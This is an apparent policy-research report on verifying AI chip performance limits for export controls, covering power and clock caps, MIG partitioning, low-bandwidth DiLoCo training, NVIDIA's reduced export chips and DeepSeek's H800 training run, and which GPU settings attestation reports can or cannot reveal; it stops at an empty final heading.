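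The experiments probably overstate the loss in one respect, because Colangelo and colleagues kept the batch size and the division of work among chips fixed while they lowered the cap. An operator who expected to train under a cap for months would adjust both.

### Fixed clock frequencies

Power caps change the clock speed indirectly, but some experiments set it directly. The best recent ones concern reinforcement learning, not pre-training. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) fixed the clock speeds of H100s and Blackwell GB200s while models repeatedly wrote answers and then learned from them. They chose one speed for writing and another for learning, and compared the results with the chips' automatic control. It ran nearly all the work close to the top speed, which was 1,980 MHz on the H100 and 2,062 MHz on the GB200.

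The table gives five of their results. "Separate groups" means that some chips wrote answers while others did the training.

| Arrangement and model | Chips | Clock for writing / training (MHz) | Energy per token | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chips take turns, Qwen 30B | 32 H100s | 1,800 / 1,500 | −8.3% | −1.0% |
| Same chips take turns, Qwen 30B | 16 GB200s | 1,875 / 1,020 | −11.5% | −0.7% |
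| Separate groups take turns, Qwen 30B | 8 + 32 H100s | 1,500 / 1,200 | −28.2% | −0.4% |
| Separate groups work at once, Nemotron 49B | 16 + 64 H100s | 1,725 / 810 | −21.9% | −1.8% |
| Separate groups work at once, Qwen 30B | 4 + 16 GB200s | 1,900 / 1,400 | −8.9% | −1.2% |

In the Nemotron run, 64 H100s did the training at 810 MHz, 41% of their top clock, and the whole system slowed by less than 2%. A verifier who assumed throughput was proportional to clock speed would have predicted a 59% loss. At the top clock, the training chips finished early and waited for the other 16 to generate more answers, so the slower training mostly filled time they would have spent idle.

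These are favorable examples. An operator short of chips would not leave 64 of them waiting for 16, and if the two groups were better balanced, a clock cut of this size would reduce performance far more. Lowering the clocks further eventually wasted energy as well, because every chip stayed on longer.

The Nemotron run is still consistent with using a clock ceiling as an upper bound. An H100 at 810 MHz can do at most 438 trillion 16-bit operations per second, whatever the program. The 64 chips stayed within that bound because they had been doing much less than their peak all along.

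The automatic control's behavior also supports using the H100's top clock of 1,980 MHz in the bound, rather than the lower clock implied by the advertised peak.

Operators have good reasons to change clocks within a single run. Sharma and colleagues built a controller that adjusts both clocks as the answers get longer or shorter, which saved up to 16.9% of the energy. In pipeline-parallel training, where groups of chips handle different layers, an earlier system called Perseus slows only the chips that would otherwise have to wait. Wu and colleagues measured a 7% energy saving from Perseus on 16 A100s, with no change in training time. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) describes setting a separate clock for each type of operation. On a consumer graphics card, this saved 14.6% of the energy needed to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model and reduced speed by 0.6%.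 A verifier who saw the clock change often would therefore have no reason to suspect the operator of hiding anything.

NVIDIA now offers such adjustments as ready-made profiles for Blackwell chips. The Max-Q Training profile can change the power limit, maximum clock, memory clock and link power state together. In *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles*, Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues (2025), who work at NVIDIA, report energy savings of up to 15% with performance above 97%. The 15% is probably the best result among several applications. If those figures are typical, a verifier would learn almost nothing about a chip's training capacity from a signed statement that it was in its energy-saving profile.

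### What partitioning divides

MIG, NVIDIA's partitioning mode, gives each partition its own SMs, cache, memory and memory bandwidth. The administrator chooses from a short list of sizes. *A Multi-Objective Framework for Optimizing GPU-Enabled VM Placement in Cloud Data Centers* (2025) lists them for the 40 GB A100, including these:

| Partition | Share of arithmetic units | Share of memory | Most that fit on one chip |
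|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.5gb | 1/7 | 1/8 | 7 |
| 2g.10gb | 2/7 | 2/8 | 3 |
| 3g.20gb | 3/7 | 4/8 | 2 |
| 4g.20gb | 4/7 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 7g.40gb | 7/7 | 8/8 | 1 |

The last row matters to a verifier because an operator can turn MIG on and then create a single partition that covers the whole chip. A signed report that MIG is on therefore doesn't show that any user has less than a full accelerator. To show that, the report would also need to include the partition layout.

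The nominal shares are only approximate on newer chips. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) measured the partitions of an H100 with a small test program. The smallest had 16 SMs each, so seven of them use 112 of the chip's 132 SMs, leaving 15% of the SMs and 17.5 GiB of memory unused. At 1,830 MHz, one of these partitions can perform at most about 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 12% of the chip's total.

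A chip divided in this way can still do a lot of small-scale training. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which several fine-tuning jobs, running side by side in partitions, finished up to 55% faster and used 42% less energy than on an undivided GPU. Small jobs leave much of a large chip idle, and partitioning lets other jobs use the idle parts. But *Managing Multi Instance GPUs for High Throughput and Energy Savings* (2025) reports that programs that move a lot of data between the host and an A100, including training for several older neural networks, slow down in smaller partitions even when they have enough memory and arithmetic units.

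Memory is a bigger obstacle to training large models. The smallest H100 partition has about 12 GB, enough to hold 6 billion parameters at 16 bits each, but training needs several times more memory per parameter. A model that doesn't fit has to be split across partitions, which then need to communicate.

### Communication between partitioned chips

Three points in NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations*, part of the documentation for MIG, affect how partitions can communicate during training:

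- A partition can exchange data directly only with other partitions on the same GPU. It cannot do so with another GPU, whether or not that GPU is partitioned.
- GPUDirect RDMA still works. This feature lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the host's processor.
- NCCL, the NVIDIA library that most training software uses for exchanges between GPUs, does not support MIG.

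Two partitioned H100s in the same server therefore cannot use the 450 GB/s that NVLink provides in each direction. Their fastest remaining route would normally be the network, at about 50 GB/s per GPU. If seven partitions shared that equally, each would get around 7 GB/s. Tensor parallelism, in which chips share every matrix multiplication, would be too slow between GPUs at these speeds to be practical. Data parallelism could work for a small model, particularly if the partitions exchanged gradients less often.

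The developer would also need something other than NCCL. *Flex-MIG* (2025) presents a system for spreading one job over several partitions, so this obstacle can sometimes be overcome. But the system is meant for small and medium-sized models, not for language models or long pre-training runs. Nobody seems to have published the speed of language-model pre-training across partitions of different GPUs. The evidence that MIG would badly slow a large training run still comes from the documentation and arithmetic, not from an experiment.

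The same limits appear to hold for Blackwell. NVIDIA's page lists the B200 among its supported chips and makes no exception for it. But NVIDIA documents the ban on direct transfers for driver release R570, and later drivers might lift it, which could weaken any rule that relied on MIG to keep chips out of large clusters. The page does not mention Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so a regulator should not assume that a partitioned Rubin chip has the same restrictions.

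### Training over slower links

A controlled experiment on link speed would train one large model several times on the same chips and change only the bandwidth. There is little public evidence of this kind for Hopper and later chips. DeepSeek's H800 cluster is the best-known case of training with slowed links, but it has no matching run on full-speed H100s. Most other studies compare whole clusters or change the software.

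Go and colleagues trained models with 30 to 175 billion parameters on two clusters, one with 64 H100s and the other with 32 H200s, both with 100 Gbit/s network links between servers. The H200 cluster had about half the total arithmetic performance but more memory per chip. The H100s were generally faster, but the H200s could be faster on jobs that needed a lot of communication if the operator divided the model carefully. Their larger memory lets a model fit on fewer chips, so less data crosses the slow network. A verifier who compared the two clusters by peak performance alone would rank them wrongly for those jobs.

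Go and colleagues also found that some ways of dividing a model used the available bandwidth badly because the software did not break its transfers into efficient pieces. Training then gets well below a link's rated speed. Better software can recover some of the loss. On four A100s, Wu and colleagues varied the number of SMs that handled communication and when each exchange began. For one part of a 3-billion-parameter model, their best schedule took 12% less time than a widely used training program, with the same links and clock.

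This makes link speed harder to interpret than clock speed. A software change can offset a moderate cut in bandwidth, and nobody can predict how much the software will improve.

### DiLoCo and its successors

Some methods avoid most of the communication instead of hiding it. The most influential is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. It divides training among several workers, each with a full copy of the model. A worker may be a single GPU or a whole data center. Each worker trains its copy separately for many steps, for example 100. The workers then combine their changes, update the shared model and continue from there. Ordinary data parallelism combines gradients after every step.

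*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests at speeds typical of home internet connections. The results below are for eight workers using standard DiLoCo. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Steps between exchanges | Perplexity | Share of time spent computing at 100 Mbit/s | At 200 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.65 | 36% | 53% |
| 500 | 22.67 | 74% | 85% |
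| 1,000 | 28.17 | 85% | 92% |

At 100 Mbit/s, an exchange takes about 1.8 times as long as 100 steps of computing. If the workers exchanged the same amount of data after every step, as in ordinary training, they would spend less than 1% of their time computing. DiLoCo raises that to 36% on a connection several thousand times slower than a server's.

Exchanging less often produces a worse model for the same number of steps. The loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, rises by 0.20 when the workers exchange every 500 steps instead of every 100, and by 0.41 when they exchange every 1,000. They could make up some of this by training for more steps, since at 100 Mbit/s they complete more than twice as many steps per hour with the longest interval as with the shortest. A comparison between DiLoCo and ordinary training would be more useful to a regulator, but these figures only compare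 exchange intervals within DiLoCo.

Newer versions of DiLoCo try to reduce the waiting without lengthening the interval. In gossip methods, workers exchange data with a few others instead of waiting for everyone. One variant in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reached a perplexity of 18.80, almost as good as standard DiLoCo, and spent more of its time computing when links ran at 200 Mbit/s. Versions that never made workers stop and wait improved much faster per hour, but their perplexity was further from DiLoCo's. Other successors overlap the exchange with computing or compress the data. Work on the approach has continued in 2026 papers such as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* and *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*.

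Home internet would be too slow for a frontier model, because the amount of data exchanged grows with the number of parameters. If eight data centers each held a full copy of a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1, each center would have to send about 1.4 TB in a ring exchange of 16-bit numbers. That would take more than 31 hours at 100 Mbit/s and just under two minutes at 100 Gbit/s.

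That second figure is the worrying one for a regulator. If the eight centers had 16,384 H100s in total, achieved 40% utilization and processed 16 million tokens per step, a hundred steps would take about 10 minutes. Even if all computing stopped during each exchange, the chips would spend 84% of their time on training. Each center would need fast internal links, but the links between centers could be tens of times slower than one H100's NVLink.

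Limited bandwidth probably would not prevent a frontier run from being spread over several sites, but it is less certain that the model would learn as well. In the experiments above, going from eight workers to 16 with the same total amount of text per step raised perplexity from 18.65 to 19.99. Doubling the amount of text to keep all 16 busy raised it to 20.91. These penalties could shrink or grow in a model hundreds of times larger. Finding out would require training one very large model both at a single site and across several, and few organizations could justify the cost just for a comparison. Until someone does, an inspector who finds only slow connections between two data centers should not conclude that they are training separate models.

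## Chips sold with reduced settings

NVIDIA has sold several chips with deliberately reduced performance, usually to satisfy an export rule. Customers have used these chips on a far larger scale than most controlled experiments reach. The table lists the main cases.

| Product | Compared with | What NVIDIA reduced | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | A100 | NVLink, from 600 to 400 GB/s | Not public |
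| H800 (2023) | H100 | NVLink, from 900 to 400 GB/s, and 64-bit arithmetic | Not public |
| H20 (after the October 2023 rule) | H100 | 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, by about 85% | Not public |
| GeForce gaming cards with a hash-rate limiter (2021) | The same cards without it | Speed of one kind of cryptocurrency mining | Driver and firmware, with checks in the chip |

### The A800 and H800

The A100's NVLink runs at 600 GB/s, exactly the link threshold in the October 2022 rule. NVIDIA put the A800 into production in the third quarter of 2022 with its NVLink limited to 400 GB/s, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. The A800 kept the A100's speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992. It therefore still met the rule's arithmetic condition and avoided control only because of its slower links.

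The H800 followed with the same NVLink limit. Its PCIe connection adds 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s, which is still below the threshold. A year later, the rewritten rule stopped considering link bandwidth, so the NVLink limit no longer exempted either chip.

NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", as TechYes (2022) reports. The wording echoes the rule's "programmable to have", but it doesn't show whether NVIDIA used fuses or firmware that only NVIDIA can sign. There seem to be no public reports of anyone restoring the missing bandwidth, which is consistent with either fuses or well-protected firmware.

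The size of the reduction was unclear at first. NVIDIA declined to disclose exactly how the H800 differed from the H100, and Data Center Dynamics' *nvidia creates pared back h100 gpu for export to china called h800* put the new link speed at around 300 GB/s. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms, and the Chinese company DeepSeek both later listed 400 GB/s for their H800 servers. DeepSeek also achieved about 160 GB/s in one direction, which would be impossible on a 300 GB/s link, which carries 150 GB/s each way. A signed statement of the maximum link rate would have settled the question for officials.

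### DeepSeek-V3's training run

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and described the run in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) added details of the hardware. V3 is now an old model, but its training is still one of the best-documented large-scale runs on chips with reduced links.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The training took 2.788 million GPU-hours.

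| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the text length it can handle, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. The total also leaves out earlier research and trial runs, so it is not what V3 cost to develop.

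*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted these numbers, but they are at least consistent with each other. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens per day, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days. Dividing the pre-training GPU-hours by 2,048 chips also gives 54 days. Zhao and colleagues also report 250 billion operations per token, which means pre-training took about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and each chip averaged 385 trillion per second. That is 39% of an H800's 16-bit peak, a normal rate for a large training run. All the numbers come from DeepSeek, so their consistency doesn't prove they are correct, but they are plausible for the hardware.

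### How DeepSeek worked around the links

Each mixture-of-experts layer in V3 has 256 specialized blocks of parameters, called experts, plus one that every token uses. The model selects eight of the 256 for each token. DeepSeek spread the experts in a layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips had to send tokens to one another and collect the results. Without special measures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

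DeepSeek first decided to avoid tensor parallelism, in which chips split every matrix multiplication between them. Zhao and colleagues explain that the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth made tensor parallelism inefficient. Without it, each chip had to hold more data, so DeepSeek saved memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results when they were needed and storing others in shorter number formats.

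DeepSeek also changed the model itself to suit the cluster. NVLink connects the eight chips in a server at about 160 GB/s in each direction in practice, while InfiniBand, the network between servers, gives each chip 50 GB/s. DeepSeek limited each token's eight experts to at most four servers, when they could have been on eight. The sending chip transmits the token once to each of those servers, and NVLink then carries copies to the right chips. This cuts InfiniBand traffic by up to half.

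The chips had to handle the remaining communication while they were computing. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that runs two batches of tokens through the layers in opposite directions, so that a chip can compute for one batch while it exchanges data for the other. DualPipe required a second copy of the parameters in memory and a lot of programming. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic, and returned the results in 16 bits.

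Most of the matrix multiplications also used 8-bit numbers for speed, and in tests on smaller models this changed the training loss by less than 0.25%. The speedup had nothing to do with links, but it makes V3's utilization hard to compare with other models'. Zhao and colleagues give 43.7% when they count attention operations in the usual generous way, slightly above the 38% to 43% that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 on full-speed H100s. However, they divide by the H800's 16-bit peak. Dividing by the 8-bit peak would give about 22%.

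### What the slower links cost

Communication took up arithmetic units as well as time. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 SMs (15%) to move data. An H100 would probably also have needed to set aside some SMs for this, because much of the work is forwarding data between the network and NVLink.

For the expert traffic, the network between servers was slower than even the reduced NVLink. If a token goes to two experts in each of four servers, the network carries four copies at 50 GB/s and NVLink carries eight at 160 GB/s, so NVLink takes about 63% as long. DeepSeek calculated that V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token instead of eight without communication taking any longer. Data from other servers would have taken just as long to reach full-speed H100s on the same network.

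Each of DeepSeek's H800 servers had eight 400 Gbit/s network cards, which Zhao and colleagues describe as compensation for the slower NVLink. H100 servers commonly have the same network bandwidth, while the H800 servers in *SMC-AI* had only four such cards. DeepSeek's network was therefore better than some other H800 users' networks, but no better than a typical H100 cluster's.

The limit's main effects on DeepSeek were therefore extra engineering work and the loss of tensor parallelism as an option. The limit might have hampered a dense model of the same total size much more, because that model would have needed to be split differently.

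The number of chips seems to have constrained DeepSeek more than the links between them did. Its network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek's chief executive has also said that the company's problem is "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money.

Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3, although *Rethinking LLM Advancement* judges V3 to be as good or better. The chips explain very little of this difference, because Llama is a dense model that needs 2,448 billion operations per token, 9.8 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. A verifier who knew only that DeepSeek's chips had slow links could have inferred almost nothing about how good a model could be trained on them.

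The number of chips and the length of the run would have been more informative. Running at full speed for the 54 days, 2,048 H800s could have performed at most 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations with 16-bit numbers, or 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> with 8-bit numbers. The actual total was well below both limits.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's later work depends even less on fast links. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that communication within a mixture-of-experts layer takes less total time than computation. New software divides the experts into small groups and starts computing for each group as soon as its data arrive, while the next group's data are still being sent.

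The report also gives a rule for how much bandwidth is enough. A chip sends three bytes for every 2*d* × 3 operations, where *d* is the width of an expert's inner layer, so the communication can be completely hidden if

**peak rate ÷ link speed ≤ 2*d* operations per byte**

For the larger V4 model, *d* is 3,072 and the limit is 6,144 operations per byte, so each GB/s of link speed can support about 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H800 running at its 16-bit peak would need 161 GB/s, which is less than the 200 GB/s its NVLink provides in one direction but more than three times its share of the network between servers. V3's experts were narrower, with *d* equal to 2,048, so the same chip would need 242 GB/s. DeepSeek reduced the bandwidth needed per operation by a third by making the experts wider.

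DeepSeek tested the software on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. It ran general inference (running a finished model) 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than strong alternatives. Those results don't measure training speed, but the formula suggests that a fixed limit on links constrains newer models of this kind less than it constrained V3. DeepSeek now advises chip designers to balance arithmetic and bandwidth, because bandwidth beyond that balance brings little benefit.

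The same software makes power limits more important because it keeps a chip's arithmetic units, memory and links busy at once. *DeepSeek-V4* identifies the resulting power throttling as a key limit on performance. A power cap would probably slow such software more than most.

Chinese developers also have alternatives to NVIDIA's reduced chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes full-parameter post-training of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. A signed setting from an NVIDIA chip would provide no information about such a run.

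### The H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 after the October 2023 rule made arithmetic performance the main criterion, so it reduced the chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory or links. The table uses the widely reported specifications of the original 96 GB H20.

| | H100 SXM | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit rate, in trillions of operations per second | 989.5 | 148 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
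| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20 falls just outside the controls. Its TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold in one paragraph of the rule. Both chips use the same 814 mm² die, which gives the H20 a performance density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold in another paragraph.

NVIDIA has not published how it reduced the H20's arithmetic rate. Users report that the chip has 78 active SMs. If each did 4,096 operations per cycle, as on the H100, the chip would reach 585 trillion operations per second at the H100's tensor-core clock, four times its advertised rate. NVIDIA has presumably also reduced the number of operations each SM can do per cycle. A verifier who received a signed SM count and clock ceiling, and assumed the H100's operations per cycle, would calculate an upper bound four times too high. The verifier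 would also need to know whether the per-cycle limit is set in fuses or firmware, because if it is in firmware, different firmware might make the chip much faster.

The H20 is weak for training. At the same utilization as DeepSeek's H800s, 2,048 H20s would have needed about a year to pre-train V3 instead of 54 days. Finishing in 54 days would have taken roughly 13,700 H20s. The H20's faster NVLink might improve utilization somewhat, but by far less than a factor of six.

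Text generation for a few users depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so the H20 is slightly faster than the H100. The advantage disappears as the number of users grows. The next table estimates how long each chip takes to produce one token for every user, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 16-bit numbers. It ignores attention and uses whichever takes longer, reading the parameters or doing the arithmetic at peak speed.

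| Users served at once | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 4.0 ms |
| 32 | 4.8 ms | 4.0 ms |
| 128 | 4.8 ms | 13.8 ms |
| 512 | 8.3 ms | 55.4 ms |

The H20 becomes compute-bound at about 37 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100. Including attention, which is memory-bound, would make the H20 look better in the last two rows. The H20's larger memory also helps, because the server has to store data about every user's conversation.

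In DeepSeek's own service, each H800 generated an average of 1,850 tokens per second with V3 and its sister model R1, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). At two operations per active parameter, that takes about 137 trillion operations per second, which is within the H20's 16-bit peak and less than half its 8-bit peak of 296 trillion. When reading prompts, each H800 processed 4,026 new prompt tokens per second, which takes 298 trillion operations per second, slightly more than the H20's 8-bit peak. Attention would add to both totals, considerably for long conversations. DeepSeek runs the two tasks on separate groups of chips, so an operator with a mixed fleet could use faster chips for prompts and H20s for generation.

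Link speed also affects generation speed. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a 50 GB/s network would limit V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user, even with no other bottleneck. Links of 900 GB/s in one direction would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200. A chip with fast memory and fast links therefore suits generation well, even if its arithmetic throughput is low.

Among NVIDIA's full-speed chips, the H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100 but more memory bandwidth, at 4.8 TB/s. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes this upgrade as aimed at text generation.

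Critics of the 2023 rule argued that it overlooked these strengths. Their case became stronger as developers used more computation for reinforcement learning, which involves generating a lot of text. In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that the US government now required a license to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. A few months later, the government announced that it would grant licenses. The January 2026 rule made memory bandwidth a formal criterion, but its ceiling of 6,500 GB/s is far above the H20's 4,000 GB/s, so it would not have stopped NVIDIA from selling a chip like the H20.

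### The 2021 hash-rate limiter

NVIDIA once tried to restrict what customers did with a chip instead of how fast the chip was. Cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers could not get them. In February 2021, NVIDIA announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would run games normally but would detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards, and run them at about half speed. That May, NVIDIA added the limiter to newly made versions of several other cards.

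The driver and firmware enforced the limit together, and NVIDIA said that checks between them and the chip would prevent anyone from removing it. But by mid-2022, miners could run the affected cards at full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and NVIDIA then dropped the limiter.

Every card had working circuits for full-speed mining. Owners had physical access to the cards and could earn money by defeating the limiter, and nobody checked the cards after the sale. An AI chip limited by firmware would also have working full-speed circuits and an owner with the access and incentive to unlock them. Attestation could help with checks after the sale, but only if the chip measured the firmware containing the limit and someone regularly requested a report.

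The limiter also had to detect a particular kind of program. A restriction on AI training that allowed text generation would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because both consist largely of matrix multiplication and reinforcement learning mixes the two. The H20's lower arithmetic rate applies to every program, so NVIDIA doesn't need to identify what customers run.

### Chip supply, software and smuggling

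DeepSeek's run shows that a company can train a leading model on chips with a 400 GB/s limit, but not how much the limit slowed DeepSeek down. Measuring the slowdown would require training the same model on full-speed chips, and DeepSeek would probably have designed a different model if it had owned those chips.

The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. NVIDIA confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used the H800, but there is no comparably detailed account of what they achieved with it. A company that struggled with slow links would have less reason to write a paper about them. DeepSeek also had unusually skilled engineers. Its affiliate had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls, and that cluster may have helped with the research that the V3 figures exclude.

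It is difficult to judge a limit's effect from the overall progress of Chinese AI because companies can also rent full-speed chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Huawei probably used another company as a front to obtain nearly three million chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Estimates of legal domestic supply also differ widely. CNAS expects China to produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank IFP, estimates that exports of up to a million chips would be about four times domestic production, which implies domestic production of only around 250,000.

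CNAS reports that Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage their critical bottleneck. This is consistent with DeepSeek's account of its own cluster, though companies that want export controls lifted have an incentive to say so.

Sales figures are also poor evidence of which limits matter. Beijing reportedly told Chinese technology companies in early 2026 not to buy H200s "unless necessary", and NVIDIA halted production of the chips for China while it waited for import approval, according to IFP. Weak sales during those weeks had little to do with the chip's specifications.

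## Which settings can change outside the signed state

An administrator can change an NVIDIA GPU's clock and power limits during a training run, and none of the attestation claims that NVIDIA lists would reveal the change. Changes to firmware or confidential-computing mode take effect only when the chip or one of its processors restarts, and the chip then measures its firmware again.

The table covers NVIDIA's hardware, which has the fullest public documentation. "Administrator" here means anyone with root access to the server. In most AI data centers, that person works for the operator.

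| Setting | Who can change it, and how | When the change takes effect | Does it survive a reboot? | Would a later GPU report show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on the board (VBIOS) | Administrator, by writing a version that NVIDIA has signed to flash memory | Next restart | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware supplied with the driver | Administrator, by installing another driver release | When the driver next loads | Yes, while that release stays installed | Yes |
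| Debug state | Not public for GPUs | Not public | Not public | Current status only |
| Confidential-computing mode | Administrator, from the host or the server's management controller | Next reset | Yes | Probably, inside a hash |
| MIG mode | Administrator, with management software | After a reset on the A100 | Yes on the A100 | Unknown |
| MIG partitions | Administrator, or users the administrator has authorized | At once | Not those created inside a virtual machine | Unlikely |
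| Clock and power limits | Administrator, with management software | At once | No | Unlikely |
| Link state | The devices at both ends negotiate it | At once | They negotiate it again | No, apart from an optional list of switches |
| Cooling and power supply | Whoever runs the server and the building | At once | Not a chip setting | No |
| Network cards | Operator, by replacing or reconfiguring them | Varies | Yes, if replaced | No, but the cards can sign their own reports |

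### Firmware, debug access and repairs

The host's administrator can overwrite the VBIOS, and Gu and colleagues list this among the attacks that confidential computing must withstand. The chip defends against it by checking the VBIOS signature, and on some boards a separate security chip repeats the check for the Foundation Security Processor. The administrator can therefore choose only among versions that NVIDIA has signed, and the next attestation report will identify the running version.

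The report does not list the versions that ran earlier. This would matter if two signed versions for the same product had different clock ceilings, or if one lacked a safeguard that a regulator required. NVIDIA could tell a regulator whether any such versions exist.

Someone with even brief debug access could alter the chip and then turn the access off again. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the research organization MITRE and two companies, therefore asks for evidence that debug interfaces have been off since boot. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card comes close to providing this, with a signed bit that stays set after someone has applied a debug token. For GPUs, NVIDIA's claims list has only a debug status.

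The SPDM standard added a common format for debug and similar modes in version 1.2, according to the change log in DMTF's *SPDM Specification* (2025). NVIDIA's network devices use version 1.1 (NVIDIA, 2025), which probably explains why the ConnectX reports label debug status as firmware configuration.

Repairs may also change the hardware that a report describes. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, its command-line management tool, lists a warning for a pending "TPC repair" as well as one for a memory-channel repair. On the H100, a TPC is a pair of SMs. The manual does not explain what the repair does. If it only disables a faulty pair, an older upper bound on the number of enabled SMs still holds. But the repair might also activate one of the H100's six disabled pairs to replace the faulty one. The disabled SMs would then not be permanently off, and a verifier would need to know what keeps the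 number of enabled SMs at 132.

### Confidential-computing mode and the register scan

An administrator can switch confidential-computing mode with a tool on the host or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. A memory chip on the GPU's board stores the choice until the next reset. Spina and colleagues expect a GPU's report to include the mode, but NVIDIA's claims list has no separate entry for it. A verifier may therefore have to infer the mode from a matching hash.

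The mode hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's roughly 4.2 million register positions twice, once with the mode off and once with it on.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% (about 333,000) | 0.02% (1,042) |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

When the mode is on, a filter in the chip returns zeros for the registers it hides. A zero could also mean that no register exists at that position, or that the register really contains zero.

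The scan is good evidence that the host can no longer read most registers, but much weaker evidence about whether the host can change settings, because it did not test writes. NVIDIA leaves some registers accessible because the host needs them to manage the GPU, and Gu and colleagues have called on the company to explain what the 1,042 accessible registers do. Until it does, outsiders cannot rule out that one of them affects the clock or power limit.

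Blocking the host's access to a register does not attest to the register's contents. Even if confidential-computing mode completely blocked the host from the register that holds the clock limit, the signed report would not contain the limit, and someone else might be able to change it. In this mode, the customer's virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. Its driver sends commands to the GPU System Processor over a channel with encrypted contents, and Gu and colleagues identified 1,588 types of command there. The mode therefore moves much of the control from the server's owner to the customer. A bank that rents a GPU wants this, but a regulator gains little if the company training the model both owns the server and runs the virtual machine.

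Confidential computing is also designed to protect the secrecy and integrity of data, not a GPU's speed. Its threat model excludes availability, so it doesn't prevent whoever controls the host from denying service. Slowing a GPU down is a mild way of denying service, and NVIDIA had little reason to prevent it.

The host can withhold a report. A regulator would have to decide how many missing reports to tolerate, because faults and repairs also cause them.

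### MIG mode and partitions

Switching MIG on or off requires administrator rights. On the A100 it also requires a GPU reset. NVIDIA says the mode then persists across reboots until someone changes it, but says this only of the A100's generation, so a verifier should not assume it of the H100. NVIDIA's *Host MIG Provisioning*, a guide for servers that run virtual machines, requires a host reboot only for A100-generation chips under VMware ESXi. If a program is still using the GPU, the MIG change stays pending until the program stops.

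Once the mode is on, an administrator can create and delete partitions without another reset, and can authorize ordinary users to do so. NVIDIA divides the chip into GPU instances, each with its own SMs and memory, and the SMs within a GPU instance can be shared among compute instances. A customer's virtual machine can rearrange its compute instances while it runs, and any extra ones disappear when it shuts down. This doesn't change how much of the GPU the customer has, so a verifier checking the customer's share would need only the list of GPU instances. But an administrator can also change that list during the day, so a layout signed in the morning may be out of date by the afternoon.

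A signed statement that MIG is on would support one weak bound on an A100's performance. According to NVIDIA's guide, the largest partition has 98 of the chip's 108 SMs, so an A100 in MIG mode is limited to about 91% of its peak performance, however it is partitioned.

Before enabling MIG, an administrator has to stop other software that uses the driver, including NVIDIA's own monitoring program. An auditor should therefore expect a gap in telemetry around a mode change and not treat the gap by itself as suspicious.

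### Clock and power limits

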